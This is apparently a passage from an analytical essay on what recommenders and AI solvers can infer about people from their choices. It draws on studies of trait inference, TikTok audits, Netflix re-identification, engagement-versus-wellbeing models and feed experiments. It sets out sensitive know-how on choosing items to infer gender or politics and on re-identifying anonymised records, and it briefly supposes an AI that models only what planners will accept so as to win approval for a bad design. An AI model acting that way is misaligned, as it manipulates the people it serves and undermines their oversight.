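An observer who can only watch what people pick from a catalogue is limited to the choices the catalogue offers. A recommender's operator controls what appears on the screen, so they can fill the feed with videos like the one in the last row and learn the same thing from about a twelfth of the exposures. The same arithmetic applies to a solver that decides which outputs to present. To identify those videos, the operator needs some users whose trait is already known.

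Bhagat and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, measured what a recommender gains by choosing its questions. New users of such services often have to rate a few items before they get recommendations. The researchers assumed that the rating user $i$ gives film $j$ follows

$$r_{ij} = u_i^T v_j + z_{jt} + \text{noise}$$

The first term is ordinary matrix factorisation. The second, $z_{jt}$, adjusts for how people of type $t$ rate that film, where the two types might be men and women. The system learns these adjustments from users who have stated their type.

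A film is a better test of a viewer's gender when the gap between its two adjustments is larger. Suppose women give a film 4 stars on average and men give it 3, and individual ratings follow a bell curve around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. A five-star rating then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 in favour of the viewer being a woman. If the averages were 3.6 and 3.4, the ratio would be only 1.35.

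The simpler of their two methods has users rate the films with the largest gaps, in the same order for everyone. The other chooses each film based on the user's earlier ratings. For every film she hasn't rated, it calculates how certain her type would be after each rating she might give, then picks the film with the highest expected certainty. It can also adjust for her taste, so a high rating for a comedy counts for less if she likes every comedy.

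The researchers tested both on MovieLens, on a similar collection of film ratings called Flixster, and on ratings of 50 television programmes by 992 Americans who had also given their gender and political party. After ten questions, accuracy (measured as AUC) was 3% to 20% higher than with other methods, depending on the data. They say that 20 films per user gave results reasonably close to those of standard methods using complete rating histories. The predicted ratings were about as good as when the questions came in random order, so a user would have trouble noticing anything from the recommendations.

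The fixed order did about as well as the adaptive one for gender on MovieLens and for party on the television data. In those cases the gain came from general knowledge of which titles divide people, and adapting to the individual added little. The fixed order did badly for gender on the television data, where no programme had a large gender gap.

Choosing questions well reduces the number needed to reach the limit of what a person's answers reveal, but it doesn't raise that limit. Bhagat and colleagues cite another study as having found five television programmes that "immediately reveal" a viewer's politics. On their own data, however, the best predictor of party reached an AUC of only 0.78, even when it used every rating a person had given.

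The experiment also replayed old records. For each user, the program could choose only among films she had already rated, so it always got an answer. A real new user hasn't seen most films, so many of the questions would be wasted. But a service that shows short videos gets a response to every one, since even a skip counts.

### The Wall Street Journal's automated accounts

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* tested how quickly TikTok adapts to a new user. Its reporters ran more than 100 automated accounts and assigned them interests such as extreme sports, dance, astrology or pets. Tubefilter (2021) reports that the accounts gave TikTok only a location and a date of birth, and that they lingered on or replayed videos that matched their assigned interests and swiped past the rest.

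TikTok first showed the accounts popular videos on many subjects, then narrowed their feeds towards the assigned interests. 9to5Mac quotes the Journal's conclusion that TikTok fully learned many of these interests in less than two hours, and some in less than 40 minutes. In a summary reproduced by the librarian Gary Price in *Wall St. Journal Video Investigation*, the Journal said that TikTok needs only one important piece of information, how long a person lingers on each video.

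One account, programmed with an interest in sadness and depression, reached its 15th video in under three minutes. At that pace, 40 minutes is about 200 videos and two hours is about 600. The 360 in the first calculation falls in this range only by coincidence, because the software's interest was far easier to detect than a person's. If an automated account watches 95% of the dog videos it gets, while other accounts watch 10%, little more than two dog videos are enough to go from 10% to 90% confidence that dogs are its interest. Most of the two hours probably went on finding the right subject among thousands and then filling the feed with it.

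The experiment recovered interests that reporters had programmed into automated accounts. An account programmed to like astrology has no underlying traits, so a feed full of astrology reveals all there is to find. For a real person, inferring an unstated trait such as an illness or a sexual orientation takes a further step, and the overlapping shares from the first calculation apply to that step. The Journal couldn't test it because its accounts had no such traits. TikTok disputed the method but said it had given users more control over their feeds, according to the Online News Association's *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, an award entry for the project.

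Later tests with automated accounts have given mixed results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) concludes that findings of this kind reproduce poorly and soon go out of date. In its own tests, watching videos on chosen subjects made an account's feed only 1.35% less similar to a control account's. Watching for longer had a stronger effect. The tests used TikTok's website, where the recommender may give some actions less weight.

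*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found much more adaptation. The researchers searched for a subject, watched the first 25 videos, and then went through 200 recommended ones, watching those on the subject and skipping the others. For cooking and for sports betting, 89 of the 200 videos were on the subject. But the feed wasn't responding to watching alone, since a search is a deliberate request.

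Automated accounts also simulate simpler tastes than people have. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertisements TikTok shows to minors, lists this among its limitations. Each of its simulated users had a single interest, whereas real adolescents have several that overlap. New accounts also may not show how the system treats someone who has used it for years.

### Viewing histories from real people

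European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and some researchers ask volunteers to donate theirs. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used viewing histories donated by 347 TikTok users, containing 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos. They analysed the first 1,000 recommendations to each of the 220 users who had at least that many.

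The researchers counted one of these videos as exploiting the user's interests if it had a visible connection to something she had done earlier, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos she had liked or watched to the end, or with any video from a creator she followed. They counted all the others as exploration, TikTok's attempts to find out whether she might like something else.

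A little over half of the videos counted as exploiting the user's interests. Some of those matches were accidental, because popular hashtags turn up everywhere. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the videos among users and found that about 20% still matched. They concluded that TikTok was exploiting people's interests in 30% to 50% of the videos. But 31% of videos also matched for five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities, regardless of subject. Subtracting that from the original figure leaves only about 20 percentage points, although this comparison is probably too strict, since TikTok would have been responding to the random actions as well.

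The share stayed roughly constant from about the hundredth video on. This is consistent with TikTok adapting quickly, but part of the earlier rise comes from the method, because a new user has few previous videos to match. The matches seemed to be personal. When the researchers placed a video from the first group at the same point in other people's histories, it matched only about 17% of those histories on average.

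Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the users with the most and the least personalised feeds:

| | Least personalised quarter | Most personalised quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos counted as exploiting interests | 31% | 74% |
| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |
| Videos liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from creators the user follows | 2% | 30% |

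They conclude from this that following and liking drive personalisation more than watching does, which agrees with an earlier study that used automated accounts. But the comparison is partly circular. When someone likes many videos, the method has more chances to find a match, so her feed looks more personalised even if TikTok ignores likes. The researchers acknowledge that these factors influence their measure. Either way, the finding is compatible with the Journal's, since TikTok can rely on viewing time when it has nothing else and still give more weight to a follow when it has one.

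This study measured how far people's feeds followed their behaviour and did not look at their traits. Entrepreneur's *Big Tech Knows What Your Kids Want*, an opinion article, summarises Australian research from 2024 that compared the TikTok feeds of 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without, covering 1.03 million videos delivered over a month. The people with eating disorders received more than four times as many dieting videos and about 44 times as much toxic content about eating disorders, but were only 23% more likely to like a dieting video.

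Real people's feeds can differ sharply according to a sensitive trait. The article concludes that TikTok pushed this content well beyond what users' likes would explain. Other behaviour, such as lingering on a video, searching for a subject or following a creator, may account for some of the rest. The automated accounts suggest that lingering alone can redirect a feed. The comparison doesn't show how few choices would produce such a difference, since the participants may have used TikTok for years and their feeds may have influenced their interests as well as reflecting them.

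### Accounts that behave like children

*#BigTech @Minors* (Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether YouTube, Instagram and TikTok adjust to a child who has given a false age. According to *Entrepreneur*, the researchers registered their accounts as adults. The accounts then behaved like an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old or a 16-year-old struggling emotionally. According to *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), which reuses the data, the profiles also varied by gender and race, making 12 kinds in all.

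All three services changed their recommendations after a single session. The accounts that behaved like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much children's content as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. Accounts that imitated struggling teenagers got over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than the other teenage accounts.

Hilbert and colleagues argue that the companies therefore have "actionable knowledge" of which users are children. This is a stronger claim than the Journal's, because age is a real trait and the accounts had stated a different one. But these users were also simulated, and a service could produce the same result without estimating anyone's age, by showing more cartoons to whoever watches cartoons. The account of a parent who puts on cartoons for a toddler would look much like a child's to the service. The legal argument doesn't require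 the services to have a label for children, though. If their software reliably treats an account as it would treat a child's, the company could use the same signal to check the person's age. Hilbert and colleagues ask how that signal might be used to protect minors.

### Finding a person instead of a trait

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for the Netflix Prize, with the names removed. It told contestants that even a subscriber who knew all her own ratings and their dates probably couldn't reliably identify them in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that this was wrong, and people often cite their result as proof that a few film ratings reveal someone's secrets.

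Their program starts with a few things that someone might know about a subscriber, such as films she mentioned at work and roughly when she saw them. It compares these with every published record and gives more weight to films that few people have rated. It reports a match only if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, which guards against identifying the wrong person when the right one isn't in the data.

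With eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates that could be off by up to 14 days, the program could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, it could still single out 84% when given eight films outside the 500 most often rated, of which six were correct. About 90% of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

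Two ratings are far fewer than 29 exposures, even though identifying one person out of 480,189 with 90% confidence means raising the odds about 4.3 million times instead of 81. The likelihood ratios explain the difference. Suppose 1% of subscribers have rated a certain film, and one in 50 of those did so in the same fortnight as the person in question. Her own record is certain to match on both film and fortnight, while a random record has a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio is 5,000. Two such films give a ratio of 25 million, ignoring any overlap between their audiences, and a record that matches on both has about a 98% chance of being hers. No video has a likelihood ratio close to 5,000 for a trait, because people who share a trait differ in almost everything else.

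Identifying a person from their choices also requires no knowledge of what the choices mean. A program that predicts gender has to learn what men and women tend to watch, but Narayanan and Shmatikov's program would work just as well if meaningless codes replaced the film titles. Its user must already know a few facts about the person and have a published record to match them with. A streaming service doesn't need the program to identify its own subscribers, because it knows whose account each record belongs to.

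The researchers also compared the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users with the Netflix data. They found strong matches for two of them, whose best-matching records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up. They could not confirm the matches, and they call the exercise a proof of concept because the sample was so small.

From one of the two records, they deduced the man's political orientation from his strong opinions of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky, and made what they call strong guesses about his religious views from his ratings of two films about Jesus. They also suggested that his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, might imply something about his physical size. Nobody checked these inferences with him. The match has a likelihood ratio in the millions or more, but each inference is based on only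 one or two films, and such ratings predict traits much less reliably than they identify records.

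## What do people's choices fail to reveal?

The Netflix subscriber could have confirmed or denied the guesses about his politics and religion. Recommenders usually depend on the guess that people want more of whatever they have been choosing, which is harder to check. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. It works well enough for someone who buys a washing machine after a week of comparing models, but it is more doubtful for someone who meant to watch one video before bed and is still watching an hour later.

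Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to show why choices can be hard to interpret. A guest at a party eats nearly all the chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. She may love chips, or she may hope that the host will put the bowl out of reach, even though she will keep eating if he doesn't. Her eating is good evidence of what she does when the bowl is in front of her, but poor evidence of whether she wants it there. The host could refill a bowl of salad with more confidence, so always assuming that people want less than they take wouldn't solve the problem.

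### Two selves, one account

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the chips example to a model of someone using a feed. The model gives the user two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and the model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The impulsive self responds only to the current video. With probability $p$ the video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue.

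While she is still interested, each video is worth $\bar v$ to the reflective self on average, and watching it costs $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video there is a probability $q$ that she is still interested. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. On average she stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ videos and then watches $p/(1-p)$ more. Her average session length $T$ and average wellbeing $S$ are therefore

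$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second formula gives a negative number, she doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a video is worth 1.5 to her, her time is worth 1, and she stays interested for ten videos on average ($q = 0.9$). The table shows what happens as the service selects videos that are harder to stop watching.

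| Chance that a video carries her on to the next ($p$) | Videos per visit | Wellbeing per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she would watch 19) | 0 (it would be −4) |

The user's viewing rises while her wellbeing falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ changes, her sessions are longest when she gets nothing out of the visit. Just past that point she quits, although her rising viewing time must have looked to the service like steady improvement.

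If the service had instead found better videos, which held her interest for 14 on average, she would again have watched 14, but her wellbeing would have been 7 instead of 1. A service that records only the length of her sessions can't distinguish the two cases.

Videos that are hard to stop watching are not always harmful, because they are often more enjoyable too. Suppose the value of a video is $1.5 + p$. Her wellbeing is then highest, at about 9.7, when $p$ is about 0.68 and she watches 12 videos. Her sessions are longest when $p$ is about 0.93, where she watches 24 videos and her wellbeing is zero. A service that kept lengthening her sessions would help her for a while and then harm her, and the session lengths would not show when this changed.

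The service in this model is trying to make its users happy, but it fails because it misreads the data. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder a feed according to the user's activity would also end up favouring whatever keeps the user there.

All of this is theory. The model assumes that the videos come in random order and that a viewer can accurately estimate how much she will get out of a visit. Its rule that the reflective self is always right is also open to question, since some people enjoy trashy television and are merely embarrassed by it. Researchers can still test the model's claim that a ranking can increase the time people spend without giving them more of what they say they want.

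### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter over two weeks in February 2023, before it became X. Twitter already ranked tweets by predicted responses, much as X does now. The researchers had 806 American users install a browser extension, which covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed.

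Each participant then saw both sets mixed in random order. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it and how it made them feel. They also judged the author's emotions and, for political tweets, the author's politics and hostility to the other side. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A positive number means the measure was higher for the tweets that the ranking selected.

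| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |

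These differences are mostly modest. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average political tweet from the ranking would be more welcome than only about 43% of the most recent political tweets, where 50% would mean no difference. For all tweets, the figure would be about 52%, so people slightly preferred what the ranking chose. But Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it uses this ranking, and very little of that gain appears in their answers. On politics, people responded more to the tweets the ranking chose but said they wanted them less.

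Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline by ranking each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's stated preferences and keeping the top ten. It was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement ranking. Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences therefore have their own distortions. But the researchers could choose from only those 20 or so tweets per person, and a platform that could search millions might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

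The participants came from a paid survey site. They were younger than American Twitter users overall, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of users in a national survey. They also rated 20 tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling. These differences cast more doubt on the exact sizes of the effects than on their direction, since the researchers got similar results when a language model rated the tweets' emotions and politics instead of the participants.

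Services rarely have answers like these, because few people fill in surveys or press "not interested". They can more easily observe whether people come back. In the two-selves model, the reflective self opens the app, so a visit reveals more about what she wants than a long session does. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender design by Agarwal and colleagues that relies on this. But the signal is crude, because the viewer in the first table opens the app whether a visit gives her a wellbeing of 5 or 1.

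### Choosing from what is on the screen

People can choose only from what a service shows them, so a record of their choices is partly a record of the service's decisions. Suppose a viewer plays 20% of the documentaries and 10% of the thrillers she is shown. If the service shows her 10 documentaries and 90 thrillers in a month, she plays 2 documentaries and 9 thrillers. Thrillers then make up 82% of her viewing history, although she is twice as likely to play a documentary when shown one.

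The take-rate, which divides plays by exposures, only partly corrects for this. Ten exposures are too few for a reliable estimate, since a viewer who played 10% of everything would still play two or more of the ten documentaries about a quarter of the time. The service has the weakest evidence about whatever it shows least, and none about what it never shows. It also probably didn't choose the ten documentaries at random. If it chose the ones it expected her to like best, her 20% take-rate overstates how often she would play the rest.

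If the service divides next month's screen in proportion to her plays, documentaries and thrillers appear in a ratio of 2 to 9 instead of 1 to 9. The ratio then doubles every month, to 4 to 9, 8 to 9 and 16 to 9. Within a year she sees almost nothing but documentaries, although she would still play one in ten of any thrillers it showed her. If the service instead gives 90 places to whichever genre had more plays, thrillers get them every month and the screen stays the same. The same tastes can therefore produce two opposite viewing histories, each of which overstates how much she likes one genre.

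Netflix's recommendations influence most of what its members stream, so most of its viewing record reflects more than members' own preferences. *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (Wu, 2026) describes a model that Guy Aridor of the Kellogg School of Management built with Netflix data scientists to separate a title's own appeal from the recommender's influence. A service can also collect cleaner evidence of preferences by showing some titles at random, though this means making a few poor recommendations.

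### When the feed changes the person

Correcting for exposure assumes that viewers' tastes don't change while the service measures them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report evidence from a randomised experiment that tastes do change. The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They paid each one to use either the algorithmic feed, which X's software selects and orders, or the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

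Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one that turned the algorithm on for some people who had been without it and one that turned it off for some who had been using it.

| After seven weeks | Kept chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Kept algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
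|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching X's feed algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions. Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though about three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said that they had not expected the effects to be so one-directional (PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

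Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts by conservatives and by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organisations. Some people started following conservative activists, and those accounts remain in the chronological feed when someone switches back. To check this, the researchers looked at what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in that feed than those who had not switched. The same mechanism could explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

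The explanation is uncertain because the researchers did not choose who started on which feed. The minority who had picked the chronological feed were older and better educated. Adjusting for these differences left the results unchanged, but people who look for the setting may differ in ways the researchers did not record. The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

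A recommender can influence even a deliberate choice like following an account, which looks like better evidence of what someone wants than a pause or a skip. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 12% followed a conservative account, against 8% of those who didn't switch. Taken at face value, about three in ten of the followers in the first group would not have followed one without seven weeks of the algorithmic feed. The estimate is rough, because the true gap could be anywhere from half a point to seven points. The left-right direction in the rebuilt X vectors came largely from follows, so such a direction may partly measure the effect of X's own earlier selections. The feed's influence on follows also complicates the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, who say that the ranking influences whom people follow and therefore what appears in the chronological timeline.

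Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed increased their use of X by 0.14 standard deviations and reported no significant change in wellbeing. This fits the two-selves model in that more use brought no measurable benefit. The model also allows for harm, which the results don't show, but questions about life satisfaction may be too blunt to pick up the effect of one app.

A recommender can also make people tire of what they like by matching their tastes too closely. Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto's business school, describes his formal model of this in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. Listeners who get only what they are most likely to engage with become over-familiar with it, and less accurate recommendations can leave them better off. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring,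 new research suggests* that, in the model, a little randomness helps people find new tastes before they tire of their old ones.

A simplified example shows how a recommender can predict a listener's pleasure correctly every time and still serve her badly. Suppose a song in her favourite genre gives her a pleasure of 5 if the previous song was also in that genre and 8 otherwise. An unfamiliar genre gives her 4 for each of the first three songs, and after that she likes it as much as her favourite. A recommender that always plays what she will enjoy most at that moment never leaves her favourite genre, because 5 beats 4. Over ten songs, her pleasure totals 8 + 9 × 5 = 53. If the recommender alternates the two genres, her favourite gives her 5 × 8 = 40 and the new genre gives her 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 28, for a total of 68.

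The accurate recommender's log would show that she accepted all ten songs, with no sign that she could have come to like anything else. How often this happens on Spotify is unknown. Knight's argument is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on how quickly people tire of what they like and come to like what they don't know.

### Dieting videos on TikTok

In the Australian study *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024), people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, received over four times as many dieting videos as other people but, puzzlingly, were only 23% more likely to like one. The feeds of people with eating disorders also contained 146% more videos about appearance and 142% more about exercise, according to figures that a psychotherapist quotes in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. People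 whose feeds leaned further towards such videos tended to have worse symptoms.

One explanation is that watch time reveals an interest that likes do not. A woman with anorexia may watch a dieting video to the end but not like it, because she is ashamed of her interest or knows that the video is bad for her. In their research review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) favour this explanation. They think that passive signals such as watch time drive a self-reinforcing loop, and they warn patients that not liking harmful videos is unlikely to change the feed.

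The other possibility is that TikTok amplified a small difference. Suppose the two groups' responses to a dieting video differ by only 23%, as their likes did, and TikTok repeatedly adjusts each feed in proportion to those responses. As with the documentaries, the difference multiplies at every step. After seven adjustments it would be $1.23^7$, or about 4.3, which is close to the gap that the study found. The fourfold difference would then depend largely on how many times TikTok had adjusted the feeds, and would be weak evidence of how strongly the patients were drawn to dieting videos.

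Researchers could compare how long people with and without anorexia watch each dieting video when both groups see the same number of them. If patients finish the videos several times as often as other people do, watch time carries information that likes miss. If they finish them only slightly more often, and the feeds diverge over weeks while the response to each video stays the same, the system is amplifying a small difference. The cleanest test would put dieting videos at random into the feeds of people with anorexia, which would be unethical. Researchers could instead use two groups of automated accounts that are identical except that one is 23% more likely to linger on dieting videos. If those feeds diverged fourfold, amplification alone would be enough to produce the result. It might still be only part of the explanation for real patients, who also search for subjects and follow accounts.

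Even a complete record of watch time would not show whether people with eating disorders wanted the videos they watched. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports interviews with 31 British adults who had a current or past eating disorder. They had gone to social media for help with recovery and described being drawn into repeated videos about bodies and weight loss.

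Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, found a possible reason for this. Of the 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags that they examined, half contained material that encourages eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. They also used the TikTok data files of 42 patients, sorting a month of videos by hashtag. Patients who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for the total number of videos each person received. With so few patients, and no information about what they searched for, the study can't show that TikTok's software links the two subjects. It does show how little we can tell from the log about why people watch, since a woman who watches recovery videos to get better may leave the same record as one who watches them to compare her body with others'.

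According to the 2026 review, the patients in Griffiths and colleagues' 2024 study found it much harder than the other participants to stop using TikTok, but the researchers detected no difference in how much the two groups used it. A service that judged satisfaction only by time spent would have concluded that the two groups were similarly satisfied.

### Predicting people without knowing what they want

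A system can predict what people will do, and profit from it, even though a log of their choices is a poor guide to their goals and regrets. These gaps therefore offer little reassurance to someone worried about what AI systems learn about people. In the two-selves model, the service never observes wellbeing. It tries different videos, measures which ones lengthen the sessions, and shows more of them. This alone lowers the wellbeing of the viewer in the first table from 5 to 0.

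The service doesn't need to know much about her in particular, either. If nearly everyone finds the same videos hard to stop watching, knowledge about people in general is enough. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the conflict between the two selves differs from person to person, so individual records would still help the service find each viewer's weakness. Twitter's ranking kept real people on the platform for longer while selecting political tweets that they wanted less than the ones they would otherwise have seen.

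Not knowing what people want does hurt such a system, because it loses the viewer without warning if it pushes $p$ past 5/6. But quitting is also behaviour, and a service with millions of users has records of many people who quit. From those records it can learn to keep $p$ just below 5/6 without learning why anyone leaves.

The other limit on its predictions is the setting. A person's record shows how she behaves in front of a screen that the service designed, and the predictions may fail if the choices on offer change. That is a serious weakness for an outsider who buys the data to learn how she will vote or what she would do with more free time. It matters much less to the service, which decides what appears on the screen and can maintain the conditions its predictions depend on.

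Records of choices are also much better evidence of what people will accept than of what they want. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, an AI that modeled only what the planners would accept could get them to approve a bad design without understanding what kind of city they hope to live in.

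## Which features of a recommender does a solver share?

A video service can predict what its viewers will accept because it records thousands of choices by the same people, among videos that touch on most parts of life, and adjusts what it shows them as they choose. Solvers have only some of these advantages, and which ones they have varies a lot from solver to solver.

Three examples cover much of the range of solvers. A theorem prover writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a mathematician who gets several valid proofs keeps the one she prefers. A molecule-design program proposes possible drugs, and a chemist sends a few to the laboratory. A coding assistant built on a general language model suggests the next lines of a program, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing.

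| Condition | Video recommender | Theorem prover | Molecule designer | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity for each user | Account | None needed | Often a project or laboratory | Account |
| Choices per person | Up to hundreds a day | Perhaps hundreds a year | About 200 in a project | Up to hundreds a day |
| How far the options relate to life outside the field | Closely | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Slightly, but the user's files may relate closely |
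| A crowd to compare with | Millions of viewers | Small | Dozens of chemists in one company | Very many programmers |
| Earlier reactions decide what comes next | Yes | Rarely | In some designs | Yes |
| Engineers update the system on adoption | Yes | Not usually, since a proof checker supplies the signal | In some designs | In some products, several times a day |
| Information about people before anyone uses it | Little | Little, unless it starts from a general language model | Traces in published chemistry | A great deal |

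The coding assistant shares most of the recommender's features in the table, while the prover shares almost none. These are typical cases, and a designer can make a solver more like the system in another column, though this usually makes it somewhat worse for its users.

### Linking a person's choices, and counting them

A system can accumulate evidence about a person only if it can link her choices to each other. Video services and commercial coding assistants do this through accounts. A mathematician can run a prover on her own computer without an account, and molecule-design software can treat a whole project team as a single user.

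The number of choices varies even more. Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, built a molecule-design system that learns a chemist's goals by asking her to judge molecules. They allowed it 200 questions, which they describe as close to the most a chemist could feasibly answer. A programmer who accepts or ignores a code suggestion every two minutes makes that many choices in a working day.

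The likelihood-ratio method shows what a difference this makes. Suppose a solver offers two outputs, and people with some sensitive trait pick the more compact one 51% of the time, while everyone else picks it 50% of the time. Each choice by a person with the trait then adds, on average,

$$0.51 \ln\frac{0.51}{0.50} + 0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.50} \approx 0.0002$$

Going from 10% to 90% confidence takes an increase of $\ln 81 \approx 4.394$ in log-odds, as it did for videos, so the solver's operator needs about 22,000 choices. That takes 110 years at 200 choices a year, or 110 days at 200 a day.

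The one-point gap is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it, because the number of choices needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the gap were five points (55% against 50%), the operator would need only about 880 choices, which would take more than four years to collect from the chemist and less than a week from the programmer. But a programmer's choices overlap with one another, as a viewer's do. If her 200 picks held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the 110 days would become three years.

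A company could limit this by not linking sessions, or by deleting its record of choices every 30 days. At 200 choices a day, it would never have more than 6,000, which would typically move its estimate for someone with the trait from 10% to about 27%. The assistant would also lose its record of how she likes to work, but that may not matter much. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, a 2025 study of 136 developers, reports that tuning a model to a single developer significantly improved its exact predictions for 41 of them. But models tuned to the whole organisation did better than the developer's own in 89% of cases at Apache and 81% at Spring, both sources of open-source software, probably because they had more data to learn from. A company that kept one model per organisation and none per person might lose nothing on average.

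The molecule designer would lose more, because its purpose is to learn what one chemist wants. One version of the system by Sundin and colleagues estimates the lower and upper limits she would accept for each of seven properties, such as molecular weight, so its profile of her consists of 14 numbers. Another version learns to predict her rating of any molecule from its structure. The researchers tested that version with a real chemist, one of the co-authors, who gave 100 ratings of how likely molecules were to act on a dopamine receptor. The average predicted activity of the molecules it generated rose from 0.18 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one of the three runs did not improve. A company could store such a profile by project and delete it at the end, but the chemist would then have to give another 100 ratings next time.

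### The ceiling of 2.3 bits

Another calculation makes solvers look far more revealing. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pick among five outputs can carry at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. At that rate, 15 picks could give everyone on Earth a different sequence, since $5^{15}$ is about 30 billion.

A pick reaches the ceiling only if people are equally likely to pick any of the five outputs. If one output is plainly the best, and nine people in ten take it while the rest split evenly among the other four, a pick carries 0.67 bits on average. Most of that information reflects the problem, how rushed the user was, or chance.

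Very little of the information in a pick needs to concern a trait. A pick between two outputs can reveal at most 1 bit. In the example with 51% and 50%, an operator who starts out 10% confident that someone has the trait gets about 0.00003 bits of information on it from each pick, or roughly 1/40,000 of that maximum. The 2.3 bits limit everything a pick could reveal, so they can show that a system hasn't learned more than a certain amount, but they are a poor estimate of what it has learned about someone's health or religion.

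### Technical options and private lives

A record of technical choices can still produce a profile of a person. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* describes separate predictors for individual chemists, each built from that chemist's selections of compounds. For one chemist, the most important property was the number of atoms, and larger fragments were more desirable. For another, it was polarity, meaning how unevenly electric charge is spread over the molecule. Such a profile might interest an employer, but it would be of little use for blackmail.

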